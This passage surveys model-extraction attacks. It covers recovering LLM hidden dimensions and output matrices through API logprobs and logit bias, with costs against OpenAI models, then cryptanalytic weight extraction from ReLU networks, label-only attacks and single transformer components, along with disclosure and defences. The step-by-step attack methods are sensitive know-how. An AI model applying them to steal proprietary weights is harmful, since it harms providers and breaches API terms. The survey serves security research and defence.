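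The second method doesn't use one of the five logprobs for a reference token, so it should need the fewest queries. But the bias gives the five boosted tokens nearly all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder. Subtracting a total so close to 1 from 1 loses most of the digits, so the attacker has to repeat queries with other biases.

The last method uses close to the fewest queries possible for an API that returns only a token. If a query can bias 300 tokens, its answer carries about 8.2 bits of information. From this, Carlini and colleagues derive a minimum that comes to roughly 3 queries per logit at 18 bits of precision. They assume that logits are independent and evenly spread over the possible range. Real logits are not, so an attacker who knew their usual distribution might need fewer queries.

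Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently and published in the same month. They found that OpenAI's API sometimes gave different logprobs for the same query, as if it were choosing at random among several slightly different copies of the model. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. The gap between those two tokens' logprobs doesn't depend on the biases on other tokens, so an attacker can use it to group the responses by copy. With four copies and top-5 logprobs, a full vector would take about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000.

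They also noticed that rebuilding a full logit vector takes far fewer calls once the attacker has h independent ones. In the toy model, if a new prompt's first two logits are 5 and 1, the other two must be 6 and 4. Likewise, in a real model, h logits determine the remaining tens of thousands. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that each further vector would take about 800 calls.

The estimate of 800,000 calls per vector for binary search seems too low. For 100,000 tokens and a precision of one millionth, it allows 8 calls per token, which matches a base-10 logarithm. Binary search halves the interval with each call, so narrowing an interval of 100 to one millionth takes about 27 calls per token, or 2.7 million per vector.

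### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024. They used the reference-token method with repeated output tokens:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Error in W | Cost of W·G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $12 |
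| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not run | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not run | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not run | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five measured dimensions were exactly right, and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Carlini and colleagues write that both attacks worked on all five models, but they mark matrix extraction as not implemented for three of them, "to preserve security of the weights". They therefore demonstrated it only on ada and babbage, where they compared the result with the real weights. There is no sign that it would have failed on the larger models, since measuring the dimension uses the same kind of data, but the $2,000 and $8,000 figures are projections.

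Finlayson and colleagues worked without OpenAI's help and published an estimate for a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They nevertheless guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the measured dimension. About 500 corrupted outputs would account for the difference.

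That guess is plausible but uncertain, because OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two. The inference that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion parameters is weaker still, because it assumes the model has typical proportions. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could have far more parameters.

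### What the ellipsoid adds

The attack described so far treats hidden states as arbitrary vectors, but a normalisation step, RMSNorm, scales every state to nearly the same length, so the states lie on a sphere (the learned gain that follows can count as part of W). A matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, a stretched and rotated sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid inside their h-dimensional subspace. Carlini and colleagues described this ellipsoid in an appendix and used it to recover a very small model's W up to an orthogonal matrix. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, developed a more robust version of the method and estimated what it would cost on larger models.

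The toy model shows how the shape narrows down G. Suppose that normalisation gives every hidden state length 5 and that the attacker has the matrix W·G from before. For any logit vector, the attacker can find the two numbers u₁ and u₂ that produce it when they multiply the two columns of W·G. Three new prompts give:

| Hidden state (unknown to the attacker) | Logits | (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 1) | (1, 1) |
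| (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 5) | (−1, 2) |
| (0, 5) | (0, 5, 5, −5) | (3, −1) |

The attacker knows that some formula a·u₁² + b·u₁u₂ + c·u₂² gives the squared length of the hidden state, which is always 25. The three prompts give three linear equations, whose solution is a = 5, b = 10 and c = 10. Setting the formula equal to 25 gives an ellipse, from which the attacker can work out how G distorted the original circle. After correcting for the distortion, the first two rows of the recovered matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular, as in W. A circle looks the same after any rotation or reflection, so the attacker still can't tell which way the rows originally pointed.

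In general, the ellipsoid determines GᵀG, so G is known up to an orthogonal matrix. For LLaMA 65B, this would reduce the unknowns in G from 67 million to about 34 million. The share of the weights the attack determines would rise only from 0.30% to 0.35%, so the main gain is knowing the true lengths of W's rows and the angles between them.

In real models, the small constant that normalisation adds to avoid division by zero puts the states slightly inside the sphere. A general fitting method can then return a surface that isn't an ellipsoid, so Finlayson and colleagues used a method that always returns one. On a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64, the recovered stretch, rotation and offset closely matched the true ones, though the stretch was slightly too small. More samples helped only up to a point, because they don't remove the error that the constant causes.

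This method is expensive for large models. An ellipsoid in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, so the attacker needs at least that many outputs. For h = 4,096, that is about 8.4 million, roughly 2,000 times as many as W·G requires. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at OpenAI's September 2025 prices as $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, assuming the latter has a hidden dimension of 4,650. For a hypothetical model with a hidden dimension of 8,192 and GPT-4 Turbo's price, they estimated $16.5 million.

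The attacker must then solve for all the coefficients together, which takes time proportional to h⁶, where h is the hidden dimension. Doubling h multiplies the work by 64, and going from 256, the largest size in the paper's timing tests, to 8,192 multiplies it by about a billion. The paper extrapolates to thousands of years on the same 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but warns against taking the number too seriously. Running the fit on graphics processors needed too much memory, and approximate methods ruined the accuracy.

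Finlayson and colleagues do not prove that no method is faster than the known ones, and they describe the difficulty as only polynomial, far short of a cryptographic guarantee. They still propose relying on this difficulty. A provider could share its ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who could then check whether a set of logprobs came from the provider's model.

### Disclosure and defences

In their blog post, Carlini and colleagues write that they had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of production models. They had a working attack in November and notified the affected providers in December. After the usual 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published later that month, after deleting the data they had collected from OpenAI's models. Anthropic had never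 offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

Logit bias matters so much because the attacker needs more than h logits for every prompt. If an API returns 20 logprobs and allows no biases, each new prompt adds h unknowns (its hidden state) but at most 20 equations, so the shortage of equations grows with every prompt. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from such an API, and considered removing logit bias an effective defence. But customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and steer a model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggest a block-list as a compromise, which would let users ban tokens but not promote chosen ones into the top five.

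Google and OpenAI took the milder measure of restricting the use of logit bias together with logprobs. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped biases from affecting its API's top logprobs. This defeats the reference-token method but still allows binary search and its improved versions, which Carlini and colleagues estimate cost about ten times as much. Finlayson and colleagues add that this protection weakens once anyone has collected h full outputs, because that person can publish them, and later attackers then need only about h logits per prompt.

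Carlini and colleagues discuss several other defences, all with drawbacks:

- Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered matrix less accurate, but also makes the model's outputs less useful. They tested noise that stays the same when a user repeats a prompt. Fresh noise each time would let an attacker average it away.
- A provider could limit the number of biased queries per prompt so that nobody collects h logits. It would have to track queries across all customers, since an attacker can open many accounts, and this raises privacy problems.
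- A developer could replace W with two layers and a non-linear function between them. The inner width must exceed the vocabulary size, so with 100,000 tokens the last layer alone would have more than 10 billion weights.
- A provider could add extra columns to W and feed them random noise. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. This hides the model's size, but the true columns remain within the larger space that the attacker recovers.

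The two groups disagreed about whether providers needed to act. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, but treated the attack as a vulnerability and gave providers time to respond. Finlayson and colleagues argued that the benefits outweigh the harms, because customers can use the same measurements to detect unannounced changes to a model. Full outputs can also help someone train a copy, but Finlayson and colleagues regarded this as an existing threat that their method only makes cheaper to carry out.

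### What provider documentation lists now

The attack as Carlini and colleagues ran it depends on API features that providers have since restricted and on models that OpenAI is retiring. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 on 28 September 2026 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 on 23 October. It still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with no shutdown date, and neither produces hidden reasoning before it answers. *openai chat completions*, a third-party summary of the parameters, lists both logprobs and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models, so older models like these are the most likely to accept both.

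OpenAI's documentation leaves it unclear how much an attacker could still do with logit biases. It lists bias values as integers. If the server rejects fractions, a binary search on one token can find the gap between its logit and the top token's only to within 1. In 2025, however, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that workarounds still gave access to logprobs for a handful of OpenAI models, and they assumed in their price estimates that an attacker could find the logprob of any token. They also called OpenAI the only major commercial provider to offer logprobs, although Google had announced them for Gemini a few months earlier.

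Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that its interface for software written for OpenAI's API accepts the two logprob settings and logit bias but ignores them. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the page also rules out temperatures below 1. Temperature matters because Carlini and colleagues suggested that control over it could give attackers another way to learn logits.

In the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked which features Gemini supported through its OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply stated that logprobs were not yet available. The reply does not establish what Google's own interfaces return.

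If an API still returns top logprobs but has no usable logit bias, the logprobs may not reveal W, but they can reveal something about the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), simple classifiers used only a model's top 20 logits to predict attributes of the input that the query had not asked about. They did better than chance with as few as 100 data points.

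## Exact extraction of small feed-forward networks

The attack on the output projection matrix stops at the first non-linear step, but researchers have recovered weights from behind several such steps in small feed-forward networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the network's input space divides into regions where the output has a constant gradient (its rate of change along each input). The gradient changes only where the input to some hidden unit crosses zero. Each boundary between regions therefore corresponds to a hidden unit, and its position and angle depend on that unit's weights.

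In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) base an attack on these boundaries. They treat the network as a cipher and its weights as the key. Their attacker works forwards from the input, one layer at a time, and makes tiny changes to real-valued inputs such as pixel brightness.

### Reading off one hidden unit

Suppose the target is f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1). The attacker knows that it has one hidden unit but knows none of the numbers. The attack has six steps:

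1. Find a point where the slope changes. Along the line x₂ = 0, the output is 0 with slope 0 at x₁ = −3, and 8 with slope 2 at x₁ = 3. Straight lines with these values and slopes meet at x₁ = −1, where both predict an output of 0. A query at (−1, 0) returns 0, so the bend is there. If there were several bends in between, the prediction would almost always be wrong, and the attacker would split the interval and try again.
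2. Measure the change in gradient. Nearby queries give a gradient of (0, 0) on one side and (2, −6) on the other, so the gradient jumps by (2, −6). Any other units would contribute equally on both sides, and the subtraction would remove them.
3. Read off the weights up to scale. The jump is the unit's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight, so it gives only the direction (1, −3). The missing scale does no harm, because rescaling a ReLU unit is a symmetry.
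4. Compute the bias. The unit's input is zero at (−1, 0), so −1 − 3·0 + b = 0, and b = 1.
5. Determine the sign, since the weights could also be (−1, 3) with a bias of −1.
6. Remove the layer and repeat. The attacker can now compute the first layer's outputs and treat them as the inputs of a network with one layer fewer. After the last hidden layer, only linear equations remain. Here f(0, 0) = 2 and the unit's output is 1, so the outgoing weight is 2.

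The attacker has to find the sign in a separate step because the bend is the same for either sign. If u = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, then 2·ReLU(u) and 2·ReLU(−u) bend by the same amount in the same place, because they differ by 2u, which has no bend. With a single unit, the output is flat where the unit is off, so the attacker can tell the sign, but other units usually add a slope there.

Suppose the network also adds ReLU(x₂ + 4) to its output. Moving along x₁ doesn't affect this second unit. At (−1, 0), the output is 4. A step to (−2, 0) leaves the output at 4, while a step to (0, 0) raises it to 6. The first unit is therefore on when x₁ is larger, so its weight on x₁ is positive. In general, the attacker solves linear equations to find a move that changes only one unit's input. This usually works in the first layer if that layer has no more units than the network has inputs.

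### Deeper layers

In deeper layers the attacker can't change one input at a time, and a single boundary point rarely reveals all of a unit's weights. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, give a small network that shows the geometry. It has two inputs, x and y, and three units in its first layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − y − 2), h₃ = ReLU(0.5x + 2y − 5)

One of its two second-layer units computes ReLU(2h₁ − 4h₂ − h₃ − 2) and feeds the output with a weight of 1. The boundary of this unit is a line that changes direction wherever it crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit:

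| Part of the boundary | First-layer units that are on | Jump in gradient | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = 0 | h₁ | (2, 2) | The weight on h₁ isn't zero |
| x − 3y = 4 | h₁ and h₂ | (−2, 6) | The weights on h₁ and h₂ are in the ratio 2 to −4 |
| x = −10/3 | h₁ and h₃ | (1.5, 0) | The weights on h₁ and h₃ are in the ratio 2 to −1 |

The attacker already knows the first layer, so the second row gives a small system of equations. Changing the inputs moves h₁ by (1, 1) and h₂ by (1, −1), and the only combination that gives (−2, 6) is 2·(1, 1) − 4·(1, −1). Both ratios include the weight on h₁, so the attacker can scale them to agree on that weight and combine them into (2, −4, −1), the unit's full list of weights.

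The bends also help the attacker tell the layers apart. The boundary of a first-layer unit is straight, so all its points give the same direction, while points from deeper units usually give directions that don't match. The attacker therefore collects many boundary points and keeps the directions that recur.

The method for finding signs often fails in deeper layers, because ReLU outputs can't be negative and about half of a layer's units are off for a typical input, so the attacker can't change the hidden state freely. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov instead tried every combination of signs for such layers. With the right combination, all the boundary points of a unit in the next layer satisfy one linear equation in the current layer's outputs, which almost certainly doesn't happen with a wrong one. This takes few additional queries, but the computation doubles with each unit in the layer.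 A layer with 20 units has about a million combinations, and one with 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. The researchers recovered first-layer weights to within about 10⁻⁶, but the error grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which can make the third unrecoverable. They therefore refined each layer before starting the next. They used the rough weights to predict points on a unit's boundary, searched near each prediction for the true boundary, and solved for the weights again from the corrected points. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

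### Results from 2020

The names in this table list the number of inputs, the units in each hidden layer and the number of outputs:

| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest error in a weight | Largest error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
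| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

(The paper gives 420 weights for the 10-20-20-1 network, but the layer sizes imply 620.) These copies are functionally equivalent for practical purposes. The 784-128-1 network, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, took less than an hour to extract. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues on a network of the same shape produced a copy with a worst-case output error of about 34. But the two largest networks have only one hidden layer, and the only network with three hidden layers has 1,110 weights.

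The output errors are upper bounds. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov reordered and rescaled the recovered units to match the originals, then calculated how much the remaining weight differences could change the output. They couldn't match the units in some networks, even though the copy and the target agreed to about 13 decimal places on a billion random inputs. They suspected that networks have symmetries other than reordering and rescaling.

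### Finding the signs in polynomial time

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. It left unchanged the other half of the attack, which recovers each unit's signature (its incoming weights up to scale and sign).

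In each of the first two layers, the attacker can find every unit's sign by solving a single system of linear equations. For small changes to an input, the change in the output is a sum of the changes in the layer's units, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. A unit that is off can't affect the output, so its coefficient is zero. The attacker measures the output changes and solves for the coefficients to find which units are off. If a unit is off but its recovered weights give it a positive input, the attacker flips its sign.

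Solving these equations requires as many independent directions of movement as the layer has units. In a test network with 256 units per layer, a typical input left 127 independent directions after the first layer, 80 after the second and about 68 from the fourth layer on. The method still works in the second layer because the attacker can usually find an input that turns on every unit in the first layer.

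For most deeper layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues used a statistical test called the neuron wiggle. Starting from a point on a unit's boundary, the attacker makes the small move that changes the unit's input most, then the opposite move. The ReLU blocks the unit's contribution in one direction, so the output usually changes more in the other.

Suppose the unit would contribute 5 to the change in output and all the other units together 1. The output then changes by 6 in one direction and by −1 in the other, and the larger change correctly shows where the unit is on. If the others contribute −3, the changes are 2 and 3, and the larger change is on the wrong side. The contributions vary between boundary points, so the attacker takes a majority vote over 200 of them. Because the coefficients in the last hidden layer are the same everywhere, voting doesn't help there, but the attacker can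 find the signs by solving another set of linear equations.

The test network classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million weights and biases. An exhaustive search would have had to cover 2²⁵⁶ sign combinations in each layer. The neuron wiggle took about four minutes per unit and gave the wrong sign for three of the 1,280 units in layers three to seven, all after close votes. The often-quoted figure of 30 minutes for the whole network is an estimate for a computer with 256 cores, which could process all the units of a layer at once.

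In this experiment, the researchers took the signatures as given and recovered only the signs, one bit for each of 2,048 hidden units, so they did not extract the network.

### Why the attack stopped at the third layer

In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) ran both halves of the attack and found that finding signatures had become the bottleneck. Each deeper layer takes longer because the attacker needs boundary points that together activate every unit in the previous layer. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, they recovered three layers and, after 36 hours on the fourth, 6 of its units. On MNIST models, refining the weights took up to 33 times as long as finding the signatures, so they left it out of their timings.

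Liu and colleagues found two errors in the method that become serious only in deeper networks. They say more computing time would not have solved the problem. One error is a shortage of equations. If only two first-layer units are on for some input, small changes to that input can change later layers in at most two independent ways. If three second-layer units are also on, the attacker has at most two independent equations for the three unknown weights connecting them to a third-layer unit. The original attack picked one of the many solutions, usually a wrong one. In an MNIST network with eight units per layer, only about 6% of the boundary points in the fourth layer had a unique solution.

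Liu and colleagues combine boundary points in pairs. Each point leaves a range of possible weights, and if both points belong to the same unit, the true weights lie in both ranges. To avoid pairing points from different units, they accept a match only when there are more equations than unknowns, because the equations from a false match would then almost certainly contradict each other. This made at least 90% of the points usable.

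The other error is to mistake units in deeper layers for units in the layer under attack. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov thought it very unlikely that points from a deeper unit would give matching answers. But the answers do match if the same units are on at both points in all the layers in between, because those layers then act as one fixed matrix. Liu and colleagues filter out many such points by following the boundary and checking whether it bends where the known layers predict no bend. In wide networks the problem almost disappears, because two points rarely have the same units on. With 256 units per layer, only 3 of 189 candidates came from the wrong layer.

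For the signs, they combined the linear equations with the neuron wiggle, using the wiggle's most confident answers to supply missing equations. They then ran the whole attack on three networks with eight hidden layers:

| Dataset | Units per layer | Hidden layers recovered | Queries | Time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 8 | 297 million | 1 h 47 min | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 | 933 million | 19 h 31 min | 73.5% |
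| MNIST | 16 | 6, then stopped | – | – | – |

Coverage is the share of inputs for which no missing weight affects the output. On about three quarters of inputs, the copies' outputs were within 0.003% of the target's for the smaller MNIST network and within 0.04% for the CIFAR-10 network. Each value in these inputs could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, so the figures don't measure how closely the copies match the targets on real images. In the network with 16 units per layer, accumulated rounding errors left only 12 signatures in the seventh layer, and these were too imprecise for the extraction to continue.

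The attack recovered 99.7% of the weights that affect the output in the smaller MNIST network and 99.9% in the CIFAR-10 network. These totals mostly reflect the first layer, which is the easiest to recover and holds about 93% and 98% of all the weights, respectively. In layers five to eight of the MNIST network, the attack recovered between 85% and 93% of the weights that affect the output.

This method cannot recover some of the missing weights, even though they affect the output. The attacker learns about a unit only at its boundary. If a unit in the previous layer is off along that whole boundary, the weight between the two has no effect there, although both units may be on elsewhere. One such weight in the seventh layer of the MNIST network mattered for 11% of inputs. In a test that attacked each layer separately, doubling the number of boundary points from 3,000 to 6,000 recovered none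 of the 8 weights of this kind, while the number of other missing weights fell from 11 to 5.

Liu and colleagues also tested their sign method on a network with 1.2 million weights, the size Canales-Martínez and colleagues had used. Their method made no errors, while the neuron wiggle alone made 15. Both groups supplied the earlier layers' weights, so neither test was a full extraction.

### Extraction from labels alone

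Many classifiers return only the winning label, so an attacker can't measure the output's slope but can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. Suppose a model answers "yes" when 2·ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) + x₂ − 1 is positive, and "no" otherwise. The decision boundary follows x₂ = 1 while the hidden unit is off, and 2x₁ − 5x₂ + 1 = 0 while it is on. It therefore bends at (2, 1), which lies on the line where the unit switches on or off. If another decision boundary of the same network bends at (−1, 0) because of the same unit, the line through the two points is x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 = 0, which gives the unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign.

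Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) describe how this approach developed in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The first attack of this kind, from 2024, again took exponential time to find the signs. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a polynomial-time method. It follows the decision boundary in opposite directions from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend that a later layer causes. The unit is usually active on the side with the shorter distance, but the method needs 100 to 1,000 starting points for each sign.

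The 2025 researchers tested this step on trained networks and used their internal states to find exactly where units switched. They later added a complete attack that used only labels, but they ran it on a network whose weights were constructed rather than trained.

Ito and colleagues find the signs without walking and usually without new queries. In the example, the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary is (0, 1) where the unit is off and (2, −5) where it is on. The second equals (0, 1) + 2·(1, −3), so it contains a multiple of the unit's weights. In a deep network this multiple varies from bend to bend, so the angle between the perpendicular and the unit's weights varies more on the side where the unit is on. About 50 bends are enough to see the difference. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units, a refined version of this test found 506 of 510 signs in layers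 two to five.

With this method, Ito and colleagues used labels alone to extract networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They recovered every unit except those that are always or almost always off. Each copy gave the same label as its target on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but this figure doesn't measure how well they agree on pictures. They believe this to be the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks.

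### What the attacks assume

All these attacks depend on favourable conditions:

- The attacker knows the architecture, including the number of layers and the number of units in each.
- The network consists of fully connected layers with ReLU units. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that the method extends to convolutional layers, which are a special case, and to other activation functions made of straight pieces. Smooth functions have no sharp bends to find.
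- The attacker can submit any real numbers as input, including values that no real image would contain.
- The target calculates with high precision, usually 64-bit arithmetic, because the attacker has to measure tiny differences between nearly equal outputs or locate a boundary very exactly.
- Except in the label-only attacks, the network returns its complete numerical output.

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov expected that a provider could easily defeat their attack by adding noise, detecting the unusual queries or returning only labels, but returning only labels no longer protects a small network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed transformers and text inputs as open problems.

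## Extracting single transformer components

Most large language models use smooth activation functions, which lack the sharp bends that the ReLU attacks exploit, and those attacks don't cover attention. In 2026 several groups used other methods to recover parameters from single attention heads and feed-forward layers. They all assumed block-level access, in which the attacker can send any real-valued vector into one component and read its output.

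A text API doesn't give this access, because its customers can choose only tokens and so can't send arbitrary vectors even to the first layer. A component's output also passes through all the later layers before it affects a logit. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, suggest that block-level access could arise where software can call one module of a model separately, for example when the model is split across several machines. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, write that nobody has solved how to derive a block's responses from a model's final outputs.

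### Inverting one attention head

An attention head is easy to recover under these conditions. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider a single head without positional encoding, whose unknowns are the merged d×d query-key matrix M and the merged value vector v. For an input of N vectors, the score of x_i is x_iᵀMx_N, and the output is the attention-weighted average of the numbers x_i·v.

The attacker first sends inputs that contain a single vector x. The softmax then has only one score, so the attention weight is 1 whatever M is, and the output is x·v. The query x = (1, 0, …, 0) returns the first entry of v, and d such queries, one per entry, reveal all of v.

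Inputs of two vectors reveal M. With two scores, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function from logistic regression, and the weight on the first vector depends only on the difference between the scores. Let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The attacker picks a vector u and sends u + e_j followed by e_j. The scores differ by uᵀMe_j, so the output is

v_j + α·(u·v), where α = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵀMe_j))

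The attacker already knows v, so they can recover α from the output and compute uᵀMe_j = log(α/(1 − α)). This equation is linear in the entries of column j of M.

Suppose the attacker has learned from the one-vector queries that v₁ = 1. The attacker now sends (2, 0, …, 0) followed by (1, 0, …, 0), which corresponds to u = e₁ and j = 1. The output is 1 + α = 1.731, so α = 0.731 and M₁₁ = log(0.731/0.269) = 1.

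This works only if u·v isn't zero. If v₂ = 0, adding e₂ to a vector changes its attention weight but not its value, so the output stays the same. The attacker can use u = e₁ + e₂ instead, which gives M₁₁ + M₂₁, and subtract the known M₁₁.

M has d² entries and each query gives one equation, so the attack takes d² + d queries, or O(d²). At d = 4,096, that is about 16.8 million queries.

In a real head, M is the product of two narrow matrices, so its rank is at most the head dimension r. Bhattamishra and colleagues exploit this by sending random vectors a + b and b, which gives aᵀMb. After enough such measurements, the attacker looks for the matrix that fits them all and has the smallest sum of singular values, which favours low rank. They prove that O(rd) queries almost always suffice, or C·2rd measurements for a constant C that they don't specify. With r = 128 and d = 4,096, 2rd is about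 one million, so the method saves queries only if C is below 16.

### How much noise the attack tolerates

Inverting a sigmoid can magnify small errors. If the true attention weight is 0.9999 and the attacker measures 0.99995, the result is 9.90 instead of 9.21. The same error at a weight of 0.5 changes the result by only 0.0002.

Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore scale the inputs down so that the weights stay between 0.38 and 0.62. They prove that the attack then works with inexact outputs and still needs only O(d²) queries. The permitted error shrinks in proportion to 1/d and to the inverse square of the bound on M's norm. If d = 4,096, the bound is 100, and the non-zero entries of v are no smaller than 0.01, the constants in the proof require outputs accurate to about 10⁻¹² to recover M with a total error of 0.5. A real attack might tolerate more output error, since the proof covers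 the worst case, but common 16-bit number formats carry only about three significant digits.

They also prove a version for an attacker who learns only whether the output is positive. The attacker adjusts the size of a probe until the answer flips, then computes an entry of M from that size. The number of queries is again polynomial but can be enormous, because the method first estimates the direction of v very precisely from random queries. With d = 64, a norm bound of 10, entries of v no smaller than 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives around 10²⁰ queries.

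### Adding a feed-forward layer

The same method extends to a one-layer transformer in which a ReLU network processes the head's output. Attention is again irrelevant when the input is a single vector, so the attacker can study the ReLU network by itself with any algorithm that works for such networks.

To recover M, the attacker sends each input twice, the second time with every vector negated. Each score is a product of two vectors, so negating both leaves it unchanged, but the average passed to the ReLU network changes sign. For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t (3 − 0 when t = 3, and 0 − 2 when t = −2). Subtracting the two responses therefore removes the ReLUs and leaves the output of a single attention head, which the attacker can invert as before. The attack takes O(d²) queries plus those required by the algorithm for the ReLU network.

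This simplified transformer has no biases, residual connections or normalisation. The extraction guarantee also depends on which ReLU algorithm is used. One algorithm requires the hidden units' incoming weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more hidden units than inputs, as in most transformers. Another has milder conditions but is designed for networks with bias terms, and Bhattamishra and colleagues, who cite both, only conjecture that it could be adapted to networks without them.

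With several heads, each contributes its own sigmoid, and the attacker can't invert their sum directly. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest using second derivatives to separate the heads, but they haven't proved that this works. Other researchers have used second derivatives to separate the units of a feed-forward layer.

### Networks without sharp bends

GELU and SiLU, two common smooth activation functions, resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. GELU(−4) is about −0.0001 and GELU(4) is about 3.9999, so GELU is almost linear far from zero and bends gradually near it.

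Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) use these nearly linear zones in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*. Their attack compares neighbouring zones and uses higher derivatives, so it doesn't need a sharp boundary. They report that it recovers weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other activations, and that for several of these functions a unit's incoming weights are easier to find than with ReLU. They can also identify a network's activation function if the developer keeps it secret. Unlike the attacks on transformer components, theirs targets a whole network, but according to Shi and Fu it covers only plain chains of layers that apply the activation to each unit separately, which excludes attention and gated feed-forward layers.

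Hasan and Vassilev study the feed-forward layer of a transformer and use the rounded part of the activation function. They measure the second derivatives of an output with respect to every pair of inputs, which form a d × d matrix called the Hessian. For one output of the layer, it is

H = Σ_j c_j·φ″(w_j·x + b_j)·w_j w_jᵀ

Here w_j holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, b_j is its bias, c_j is its outgoing weight, and φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. The entry of w_j w_jᵀ in row a and column b is the product of entries a and b of w_j. Choosing another input point or another output changes the coefficient of each w_j w_jᵀ but not the matrix itself, so every Hessian is a weighted sum of the same matrices, which the attacker has to recover.

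Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (1, 1). If their coefficients for one output are 2 and 1, that output's Hessian has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). This matrix alone isn't enough to identify the units, because the directions (3, 1) and (0, 1) with coefficients 1/3 and 2/3 produce it too. If the units' coefficients for a second output are 1 and 3, its Hessian has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 3). No coefficients for (3, 1) and (0, 1) produce this second matrix, and only the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) can produce both. Their signs remain unknown, since w and −w give the same matrix.

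### Estimating curvature from queries

The attacker can't observe second derivatives but can estimate them from nearby outputs. For a single input and a small step δ, the estimate is

[f(x + δ) − 2f(x) + f(x − δ)]/δ²

With f(x) = x², x = 1 and δ = 0.1, this gives (1.21 − 2 + 0.81)/0.01 = 2, which is correct. For a pair of different inputs, the attacker needs four queries, one for each way of moving both inputs up or down. With d inputs, one complete Hessian takes

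1 + 2d + 4·d(d − 1)/2 = 2d² + 1

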